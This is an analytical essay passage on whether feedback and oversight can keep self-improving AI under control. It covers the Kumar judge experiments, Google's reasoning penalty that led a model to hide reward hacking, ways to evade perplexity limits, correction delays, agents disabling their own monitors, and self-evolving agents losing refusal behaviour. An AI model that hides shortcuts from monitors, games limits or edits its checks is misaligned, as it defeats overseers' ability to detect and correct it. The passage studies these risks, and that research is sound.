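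Others still find the older theorem useful. In May 2026 Bradly Alicea, Morgan Hough, Amanda Nelson and Jesse Parent published an article about it in a Royal Society journal. The article is summarised in *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026) by JOPRO, a research organisation that Parent founded. They treat the regulator's mapping as a compressed "world model" for machines that learn, and add a second-order version in which an internal model monitors the system and oversees the loop between system and regulator. Their abstract describes the mapping as one-to-one, which is stricter than Conant and Ashby's theorem. The theorem lets many states share a response, and this sharing produces the compression. The article also discusses physical systems that challenge the idea of a close match between regulator and system when conditions are uneven or unfamiliar.

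Unfamiliar conditions are normal for self-modifying AI. A checker that could once distinguish everything it needed to may no longer be able to after the system changes, for the reason von Foerster gave about machines whose responses depend on their history.

### What a judge has to see

Kumar and colleagues tested how much a checker's performance depends on what it can see. Many companies use a second language model, the judge, to read a first model's output and report its faults. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The first model retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. A judge shown only this answer reported no faults in three separate runs. When it was also shown the passages, it reported that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

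The main experiment used responses that two small open models had written to instructions with requirements a program can check, such as a length or a format. The judge reported faults to the models, the models revised their responses, and the program counted how many requirements the revisions met. On a set of 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues varied how many of the requirements the judge saw.

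| Feedback to the model | Change in requirements met, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge saw none of the requirements | −12.0 |
| Judge saw 63% of them | +4.2 |
| Judge saw all of them | +4.8 |
| No judge, only an instruction to revise | +5.9 |

Giving the judge better information turned a harmful loop into a slightly helpful one, and most of the improvement came before the judge had seen everything. But the last row is a problem for supporters of feedback, because feedback from a fully informed judge worked no better than telling the model to look again. The models still had the instruction in front of them and could find many of their own mistakes.

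In a larger run on 1,080 responses, the judge was not shown the requirements, and its reports led the models to repair 90 failures but break 331 requirements they had already met. When the models were only told to revise, they repaired 98 failures and broke 56 requirements. In more than half of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged something that was correct, and the rest were side effects of other edits. Over three rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

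Weakening the correction, by having the models act on only the judge's most serious complaint, reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. This corresponds to lowering K in the control formula given earlier, which slows the damage caused by a bad sensor but does not prevent it.

The accuracy of a report mattered more than the amount of information in it. A score from 1 to 5 produced a gain of 3.6 points, and a written critique produced a gain of 5.9. A list of requirements that the judge thought the response had failed produced a gain of only 1.3, because the judge wrongly included so many. The same kind of list from the checking program, which makes no mistakes, produced a gain of 7.4. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Ashby's limit on a regulator's channel is "necessary but far from sufficient".

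The harm from a badly informed judge seems fairly robust. It appeared again with a different judge, and again when the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements stated elsewhere, as can happen in a commercial product. The benefit of an informed judge is less certain. When the judge could see the problem, the share of correct arithmetic solutions fell by two points with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and rose by almost six with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The instruction to revise, which helped a lot with the first task, cut correct arithmetic solutions from 88% to 69%.

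Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from cybernetic theory failed, so the measurements are better evidence than the theory that suggested them. The loop also corrected pieces of text without changing the models. An AI system that retrained itself on a judge's mistaken reports would carry the damage into every later task, but the study did not test this.

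### When the standard moves what it measures

Even an accurate sensor can stop tracking its subject if people respond to being measured. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For instance, a bank that charges high interest to customers it expects to default makes them more likely to default.

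Suppose a regulator requires every new AI model to reach the average score of the models already on the market, on a safety test with no maximum. The average is 50 before there is any standard. Developers then train their models with the test in mind, and the average moves by a fraction e of any change in the standard:

average = 50 + e × standard

The regulator updates the standard to the new average, developers respond, and so on.

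| Share of each change that the market follows (e) | First four standards | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 | Settles at 100 |
| 1 | 50, 100, 150, 200 | Rises by 50 each time |
| 1.2 | 50, 110, 182, 268 | Rises faster and faster |

Each change in the standard is e times the one before. If e is below 1, the changes shrink and the standard settles at 50 / (1 − e), but if e is above 1, they grow. In that case, a regulator who moves only part of the way each time will slow the standard's rise but not stop it, because every partial step still leaves the market further ahead.

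Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses the standard that best fits the latest data, judged by a loss function that gives a number to each kind of error. The process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the population can shift for each unit of change in the standard, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the standard moves away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the standard or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition reduces to e below 1. When the condition fails, repeated updating may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it does not always do so.

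At the stable point, the standard fits the market it produced, but another standard might have produced a better market. We also can't tell from these scores whether models became safer, because the table would look the same whether developers had removed real dangers or had only taught their models to recognise the test.

### A penalty on the sensor

An accident at Google gives a rare look at a developer's training process changing its own sensor. The sensor was the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, which people or other programs can read for signs of trouble. In one small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, to this written reasoning.

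Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the frequency of shortcut language would have thought that the penalty was working.

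The 61% measures wording, while the other two percentages are shares of the shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. The number openly mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than the drop in wording suggests.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, there were only two runs, and neither was part of a model that Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

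The reasoning served as a sensor in the control loop, but the penalty made training change the sensor itself. Thermometers do not have this problem because heating the water does not change their markings. A developer can still act on what the reasoning reveals, for example by repairing the task that allowed the shortcut. The error signal then changes the task instead of teaching the model which words to avoid. But the repaired task also shapes later models, so this only partly protects the sensor. The self-improving systems in Millidge's proposal would need many such sensors, and every round of correction would risk distorting them.

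### A speed limit for AI

In late 2026 two of the leading AI companies disagreed about which number a shared limit on AI development should use. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). For N tokens whose actual probabilities were p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

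(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/32 in the next, its perplexity over the two would be 8, the same as if it had chosen among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers track during the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large collection of text.

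Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this first stage and that later methods mainly put it to use. He therefore wants developers to compare perplexity and agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. He published OpenAI's figures, though they show competitors where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for this and called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

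Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

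His first objection is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

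Kaplan also thinks companies could easily get around the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Finally, a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more in the second, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

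The second objection is that developers would game a limit based on loss, as Goodhart's law predicts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. One likely reason is that developers wanted the loss to be low and had no reason to disguise it. Under a limit they would want it to look high, and making a model appear worse at prediction is much easier than making it better.

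*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could evade a limit on perplexity. The company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Since the model would give every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot this at once, but would find it harder to tell whether a company was cheating if it changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained for something other than predicting the next one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

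Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress even if nobody cheated. Ivanov examined models whose weights are public. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for those models, especially if the limit led companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

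Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They think that even a partial slowdown is valuable, and that the parties could amend the standard as they learned how companies evaded it. They point out that Pachocki had already listed the neglect of later training as a weakness of the idea. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, which could allow a sudden jump if someone broke or relaxed the limit.

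Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. More measures make a limit harder to game, and Pachocki also wanted measurements besides perplexity. But the hardest measure to define may be the milestone for relaxing the limit. Perplexity has a formula, but nobody has an equally clear number for how well people understand and monitor AI, and a company eager to move on would have good reason to prefer a lenient one.

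### Do fixed rules avoid the problem?

A fixed rule avoids one of these difficulties. In the safety test example, the standard could run away only because the regulator kept updating it. If the regulator set it at 50 and left it there, the average would move once, to 75 or 110 depending on e, and then stay there. Developers would also gain nothing from trying to influence the next standard.

Fixed rules can be gamed too, because an inspector must measure compliance with them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* examines rules that apply extra scrutiny to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An executive order under President Biden, no longer in force, used such a threshold and added up the computing from both stages of training. Developers now also rely on methods such as training a model on another model's outputs or on AI-generated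 data. The computing used for these methods is often not counted, so the total covers a shrinking part of what makes a model capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found that laws being prepared or revised in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

Fixed rules work best when people can state exactly what they want and a program can check it, as with Pesce's proof checker. The most helpful feedback in Kumar and colleagues' main experiment came from such a program, which applied requirements that neither the judge nor the model could change. But to enforce a rule such as "The model must not deceive its users", someone has to design a test for deception, and every argument about noise, missing information and pressure on the sensor applies to that test.

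A written rule can prolong a measurement problem. When developers find a way to make models more capable without crossing a computing threshold, the regulator has to notice, and a legislature may have to change the rule. Until then, companies can keep releasing models that the rule was meant to cover.

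## Can correction arrive in time?

Legislatures can take years to amend a rule, and Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people in general might be too slow to correct their machines. They may understand what a machine is doing only after it has caused damage. He imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output. Its owner can switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

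### How much delay a loop can tolerate

In the earlier example, a system's error grew by 20% a round and the overseers subtracted half of it in the same round. Suppose now that testing and deciding take time, so they subtract half of the error as it stood d rounds ago:

e(t+1) = 1.2 × e(t) − 0.5 × e(t − d)

The error starts at 0.01 and goes uncorrected until the first measurement arrives. With d = 2, the error rises to 0.014, swings to 0.011 on the other side of the target by round 9, and returns to 0.009 on the first side by round 16. The swings are shrinking, so the loop is stable. With d = 3, the error peaks at 0.017, then at 0.028 on the other side, then at 0.047, and the peaks keep growing. Part of each correction now arrives after the error has changed direction, so it adds to the error.

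A gentler correction would help, within limits. The table shows which strengths bring the error back to zero.

| Delay in rounds | Correction must be more than | Correction must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 220% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 20% | 37% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% |
| 5 or more | No strength works | No strength works |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. Let g be the growth rate and K the strength of the correction, and suppose the error changes by a small amount Δ each round. The old measurement is then about e − dΔ, so

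Δ = g × e − K × (e − dΔ), which gives Δ × (1 − Kd) = −(K − g) × e

The error shrinks if K is greater than g and Kd is less than 1. Both conditions can be true only if d is less than 1/g, which is five rounds at 20% growth per round and two at 50%.

A regulator with a good model of the system can do better. If it knows the growth rate and keeps track of which corrections are already on their way, it can calculate today's error from an old measurement. With a perfect model and no new disturbances, this works at any delay. But a new disturbance grows until the regulator measures it. A disturbance of 0.01 grows to 0.025 after five rounds, 0.06 after ten and 0.38 after twenty.

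The regulator's model also has to be accurate. If the error grows by 25% per round and the regulator assumes 20%, a prediction from a measurement ten rounds old will underestimate the error by about a third. Millidge counted feedback's ability to work with a rough model as an advantage. That is true when feedback is fast, but a slow loop depends much more on its model.

### Respect for the unstable

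Stein (2003) explains engineers' more general version of this limit in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed form of a lecture he gave in 1989. Most people can balance a long broomstick on one hand, but a short stick is harder and a very short one is impossible, because it falls faster than a person can react. He estimates that the difficulty rises steeply below about a foot and a half.

Behind this is a rule that the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered, which applies to every controller that keeps a system stable:

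∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable parts)

S(ω) is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, and the integral covers all frequencies. Where the loop damps a disturbance, S is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. If the system is stable by itself, the right-hand side is zero, so damping at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Stein compares a control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but never gets rid of it. If the system is unstable, amplification outweighs damping, and the gap is larger when the instability grows faster.

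Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its equipment could respond accurately only about 6.7 times as fast as its instability grew, and several design teams failed to find a controller with the usual military safety margin. The X-29 flew under a relaxed standard and completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein's rule of thumb is that equipment should respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. In the example above, an uncorrected error takes about five and a half rounds to grow by the corresponding amount (2.7-fold), so the rule would require a response within about half a round. Nobody knows whether a margin for aircraft suits AI development, but it suggests that a feedback loop may have a thin safety margin long before the delay reaches five rounds.

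Stein adds that no controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system against every disturbance. Suppose an error grows by 20% a round and the overseers can reduce it by at most 0.1 a round. An error above 0.5 grows by more than 0.1 a round, so it keeps growing however quickly they respond. Saab's Gripen fighter crashed in 1989, and again in 1993, when its control surfaces could not move fast enough to make the corrections its computer commanded.

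### The delayed neutrons of AI development

Pesce argues that AI development is still governable for the same reason a nuclear reactor is. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms, and each generation takes well under a thousandth of a second. No operator or mechanical rod can react that fast. But a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, emerge seconds late, and engineers run the reactor so that the chain reaction cannot keep going without them. This slows the reaction to a pace that control rods can match.

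In AI, Pesce sees similar delays in the months it takes to train a new generation of models and the three to four years it takes to build a chip factory. Power stations take even longer. He also counts approvals, such as requiring a human signature before a system may work within wider boundaries. These delays give a regulator more time by slowing the process, whereas a slow review uses up that time.

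Pesce thinks the helpful delays are shrinking. Systems that improve while in use don't have to wait for the next training run, and competition rewards companies that drop approvals. He wants insurers to help preserve these approvals, because premiums can change faster than laws. From the 1760s, Lloyd's Register sent surveyors to grade ships, and a badly graded ship was so expensive to insure that nobody would give it cargo. An AI insurer would ask how many months pass between versions of a system and how many people can refuse a change. It would decline to cover a system that retrained continuously with no approvals.

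Pesce lists several weaknesses of this plan. States and armies insure themselves, and there is little loss history for calculating how AI systems fail together. A single dominant insurer could also fail with its customers, as AIG nearly did in 2008, when the US government committed $182 billion to support it. Timing is a further problem. An insurer can raise a premium in a day, but only after learning that the risk has risen, so insurance speeds up the response to a risk without speeding up its detection. Companies could also go without cover until a legislature made it compulsory.

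The comparison with reactors has limits. Physics guarantees the delayed neutrons, whereas companies can remove most of the delays in AI development, as Pesce acknowledges. Ordinary reactors are also protected by their fuel and moderator, which have stabilising effects as they change temperature, according to the European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor*. Chernobyl's reactor had too little of this protection at low power, where extra steam strengthened the reaction. Short's *Chernobyl—How It Happened* describes a 600-fold rise in power within four seconds. AI research may have a natural brake too, since good ideas get harder to find, but its strength is unclear.

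### How fast is AI development moving?

The best public evidence on the pace of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying data on models, computing and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

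The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This weakens Pesce's comparison, because a reactor below the danger point needs its delayed neutrons, whereas AI research sped up even though chip factories take years to build.

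In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two, because their labour is only one input alongside computing power for training and experiments. On her assumptions, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress at first, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain it as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report that they work about 12 times as fast. Both estimates are rough, but if they are close to correct, safety reviewers will fall behind unless AI speeds up their work to a similar extent.

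Measurements can also be out of date when they arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A sixteen-week delay is long at the current pace of AI progress. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures judged from a single 2026 release, Claude Mythos Preview, that more than eight months of progress had happened in two, though Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

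The delay example shows how such an acceleration affects a regulator. Suppose again that errors grow by 20% each round. A round takes four months at first, then two months after progress doubles in speed.

| Response | Delay in four-month rounds | Delay in two-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review after 16 weeks | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Insurance renewal after a year | 3 | 6 |
| New law after three years | 9 | 18 |

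The law is too slow in both cases, since the limit is five rounds. The EU AI Act, for example, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The insurer renews yearly throughout, which is fast enough before the acceleration but too slow after it. The review still works after the acceleration, but it needs a gentler correction. The lengths of the rounds are invented, and nobody has measured how fast errors in a model's values grow.

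Anthropic's safety policy makes some allowance for delay. As Cotra describes it, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress to double and AI research by AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Including expected progress is a form of feedforward, since it allows the company to respond before measurements show the acceleration. But it works only as well as the company's forecasts, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who are professional forecasters of AI progress, had to bring their forecasts forward sharply after METR's report (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

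### Pausing between rounds

Millidge proposes dealing with delay by pausing the system after each round of self-improvement while its overseers test it. In the arithmetic, the error grows with each round rather than with time, so if nothing changes during the pause, the delay is zero rounds however many weeks the tests take.

Pausing for tests slows a company more as AI speeds up research. If a round of research takes eight weeks and the tests take two, a company that always pauses works at 80% of its full speed. If AI shortens the round to one week and the tests still take two, the company works at a third of the speed of a competitor that skips them. Faster tests would reduce the gap, but a test of how a system behaves over several weeks of use can't be shortened much.

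Other changes may also continue during a pause in training. Agents already in use can keep adding to their memories, and researchers can collect improvements to apply all at once when the pause ends. The next round of training would then change the system more than the overseers had planned for.

Enforcement is the harder problem. A company can impose the pause on itself, but its rivals gain if it does. The evaluators now working inside AI companies can publish criticism but cannot order a halt. A government could require its approval before each large training run, but only within its own territory, and it would need to detect undeclared runs. The leading countries would also have to agree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. By Patel's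 account, they agree that antagonising China makes no sense if a global treaty may be necessary.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Unlike a pause for a set of tests, this has no obvious end, so the parties would need to agree on what counts as "much better". No authority can currently impose either kind of pause on all the leading developers.

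### Rules that change too quickly

Wiener pointed out that problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster, so a regulator can be too quick as well as too slow. In *When Governance Falls Behind*, Lingenfelter (2026) describes correction as a race between how fast a system changes and how fast its governors learn, but warns that hasty action can be as dangerous as delay.

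Suppose an authority loosens its rules for AI agents whenever monthly incidents fall below 10 and tightens them whenever they rise above that. There are 14 incidents a month under loose rules and 6 under strict ones, but each change takes three months to show in the reports. The authority tightens the rules, sees the number fall three months later, and immediately loosens them. Three months after that, the number rises and the authority tightens them again. The rules keep changing every three months, and companies can't plan around them.

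Control engineers prevent this kind of rapid switching with a dwell time, a minimum period for which a setting must stay in force. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) includes dwell time and delay in the mathematics of a conceptual model for companies whose computer systems run on AI agents. Goujon reports no empirical results.

An asymmetric dwell time would suit safety rules better. Restrictive changes would take effect at once, while permissive ones would have to wait. If the authority in the example must keep strict rules for at least 12 months, it has strict rules for 12 months out of every 15 instead of three out of every six, and average incidents fall from 10 a month to 7.6. The authority still loosens the rules too far each time, so the cycle continues, but more slowly.

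The asymmetry has drawbacks. Someone could report false incidents to force a restriction that lasts a year. It is also not always clear which changes are restrictive. Taking away an agent's permissions looks cautious, but it isn't if the agent is keeping a hospital's computers running. An exception for emergencies would deal with such cases, but it would also give companies a reason to describe their requests as emergencies.

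### When a fixed limit beats a late correction

Wiener advised that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, we should make quite sure of its purpose before starting it. Suppose, for example, that harm becomes irreversible at an error of 0.05, errors grow by 20% a round, and overseers respond after three rounds. They have time to correct a disturbance of 0.01, which takes nine rounds to reach 0.05, but not one of 0.04, which takes two. A fixed limit on the size of each change could prevent the larger disturbance and leave the smaller one to feedback. For example, a rule might forbid any single update from giving an agent access to more than one new system.

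A limit on an AI system has to work at the system's speed, but enforcing a limit that quickly is easier than revising it that quickly. In BLOG@CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel proposes building the rules into the software, which would then enforce them without waiting for a person. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, while each new algorithm waited weeks for legal review.

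One reader objected, much as Sawaf does, that the system would be governing itself. Chandel replied that people would still define the rules, and that the software would stop and call a human in any high-stakes case. If so, his proposal is fixed rules with automatic enforcement. But he also wants systems to interpret "evolving policies" without human mediation. The objection is stronger there, because the need for speed doesn't justify letting the software decide what a new policy means. He reports better reliability than manual review but gives no figures.

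A fixed limit can be wrong from the start, or become wrong as the system changes. People can revise it over months, as long as it holds in the meantime.

At Chernobyl, the operating rules set the right limits, but the operators broke them. The rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, where it was unstable, and required at least 30 control rods in the core. On the night of the accident, the operators ran it at 200 megawatts with six to eight rods, and at least twice they switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When the power began to surge, the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein believes that an automatic shutdown would have saved the plant even late in the sequence. He blames the designers for relying on written rules without reliable hardware to enforce them. An AI agent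 with write access to its own monitor could disable it, as the operators disabled the shutdown circuits.

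## Does correction survive when the system rewrites itself?

A self-modifying AI system may be able to edit both its own behaviour and the equipment that corrects it. The regulator then needs regulating too, and a feedback loop that worked at first can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it.

Correction that works in early rounds can fail later if self-modification weakens it. In the earlier example, an error of 0.01 grows by 20% a round and overseers subtract half of it. Suppose that each round of self-modification also makes the correction 5% weaker than it was in the round before, perhaps because the system drops some of the records its overseers use. The error still shrinks for 18 rounds, to 0.0007. From the 19th round the correction removes less than 20% of the error, so the error starts to grow, and after 48 rounds it is larger than it was at the start.

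### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

How serious this is depends on what the system can change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls self-improvement bounded when a fixed outside evaluator judges it, and open-ended when the system can also change the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. For example, self-improvement is bounded when an agent rewrites its code to pass a fixed set of tests, but open-ended if the agent can also rewrite the tests.

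Chen and colleagues also classify systems by who or what checks the changes. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person reviews each change. A human-on-the-loop design uses an automatic signal to evaluate changes, while people audit the results and decide what goes into use. A closed loop makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. The examples in the table combine the two classifications.

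| Who checks | The criteria are fixed | The system can change the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A programmer reviews every change an AI makes to a program | A programmer also reviews every change it makes to the tests |
| Human on the loop | A model retrains on its mistakes, and staff approve each release | A model revises its own tests, and staff audit the results now and then |
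| Closed loop | Ashby's homeostat | A system redefines "better" and acts on the new definition |

A closed loop can therefore be bounded. The homeostat changed its settings without anyone's approval, but none of those changes could move its alarm limit. Nearly all the work in the survey concerns bounded systems with a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues see the greatest danger in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, which are in the bottom right of the table.

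Bounded self-improvement has produced gains in ordinary use. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized language model for customer service at the Chinese company Meituan that retrained five times on its own failures. The share of its conversations that failed inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model it was replacing. User satisfaction started 4.6 points below the commercial model's and was 1.7 points above it in the latest period.

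The model supplied the failures and acted as its own teacher, but it did not decide what counted as a failure. A separate, more powerful model inspected the conversations, a simulator recorded whether a refund had gone through, and a person approved each release. The results are good evidence that feedback can improve a model that trains on its own experience when the checks are outside the model. They concern customer service mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a model with more freedom would interfere with the checks.

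### The argument for regulation from inside

Some cyberneticians think the checks belong inside the system. In *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026) argue that an external harness has access only to a model's outputs, has only a few ways to intervene, and works from information that lags behind the system's current state. By Ashby's law, a regulator that can distinguish so little cannot control everything the system might do. A self-regulating system has direct access to its internal states, so it avoids both the bottleneck and the delay. They conclude that no external harness, however sophisticated, can match it, and add that nature has never had external harnesses.

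Part of this is convincing. If an agent fills a gap in a customer's records with a guess, its internal signals may reflect the uncertainty several steps before it sends an email based on that guess. A harness that inspects only emails can't detect the problem until the email. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that language models have an internal signal of whether their current attempt is on track.

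However, researchers found that signal by examining models from outside. A developer who holds a model's weights can inspect far more than its outputs, so the argument applies mainly to companies that build a harness around someone else's model.

A bigger problem is that having access to information doesn't guarantee good use of it. The image model described earlier had perfect access to its own confidence, and adjusting itself to raise that confidence could make it surer of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues collect similar results for language models:

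- Without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They do better at rechecking explicit requirements.
- When models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information, the amount of real change fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round got them moving again.
- Training that rewards a model according to its own confidence gives too much reward to mistakes the model is sure about.

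The most impressive counterexample in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks without human involvement and placed 8th among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Partway through, it detected that its own development score was reaching record highs while its external results were not improving. It then began to count a very high development score as evidence against a candidate. An AI system can therefore discover that its sensor has failed, but this one needed an external result for comparison. If it had also been able to edit the leaderboard, the discrepancy might never have appeared.

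Sheldrake and Scheffler are developing a programming language, Varela, that also keeps some things outside the model's control. People set the governing constraints, a language model proposes changes, and the software checks each proposal against the constraints before it takes effect. Varela resembles the homeostat in this respect, but they have not yet published an evaluation of it.

The design suggests that where a check runs and who can change it are separate questions, though the argument treats them as one. A check can run inside the system while outsiders control its contents. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter position, that inputs which influence an agent can also reach any control inside its running program. On that view, the check should run in a separate program whose memory the agent cannot access.

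### What self-modification does to safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows). The decline in self-trained models reported earlier is one of its four results. For three of the four, the researchers measured safety before the changes, after them, and after a simple repair.

| What changed | What the figures measure | Before | After | After the repair |
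|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first row concerns a small language model that trained itself by setting and solving coding problems, then received a round of safety training as a repair. It responded safely to 256 of 400 harmful requests before the self-training, 238 after it, and 251 after the repair. The final shortfall of five is too small to mean much by itself. The initial decline is better established, because all four models that trained this way became less safe on all three general safety tests. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful material would not have prevented the decline.

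The memory result is more alarming. A coding agent did three rounds of ordinary programming work and saved summaries of the strategies that had helped. Its weights did not change, but when it was given those summaries, it refused barely half of the requests for malicious code. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules reversed little more than a quarter of the drop in refusals.

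In the workflow experiment, an automatic optimiser added a step that produced three answers and chose one. The step looked harmless, but it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. Adding a reminder about safety at that step recovered about a quarter of the loss in safety.

The researchers found that agents built on eight leading models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, though they did not measure a decline for tools. When given software containing hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused to turn it into a tool only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for safety first raised that rate to 69.0%.

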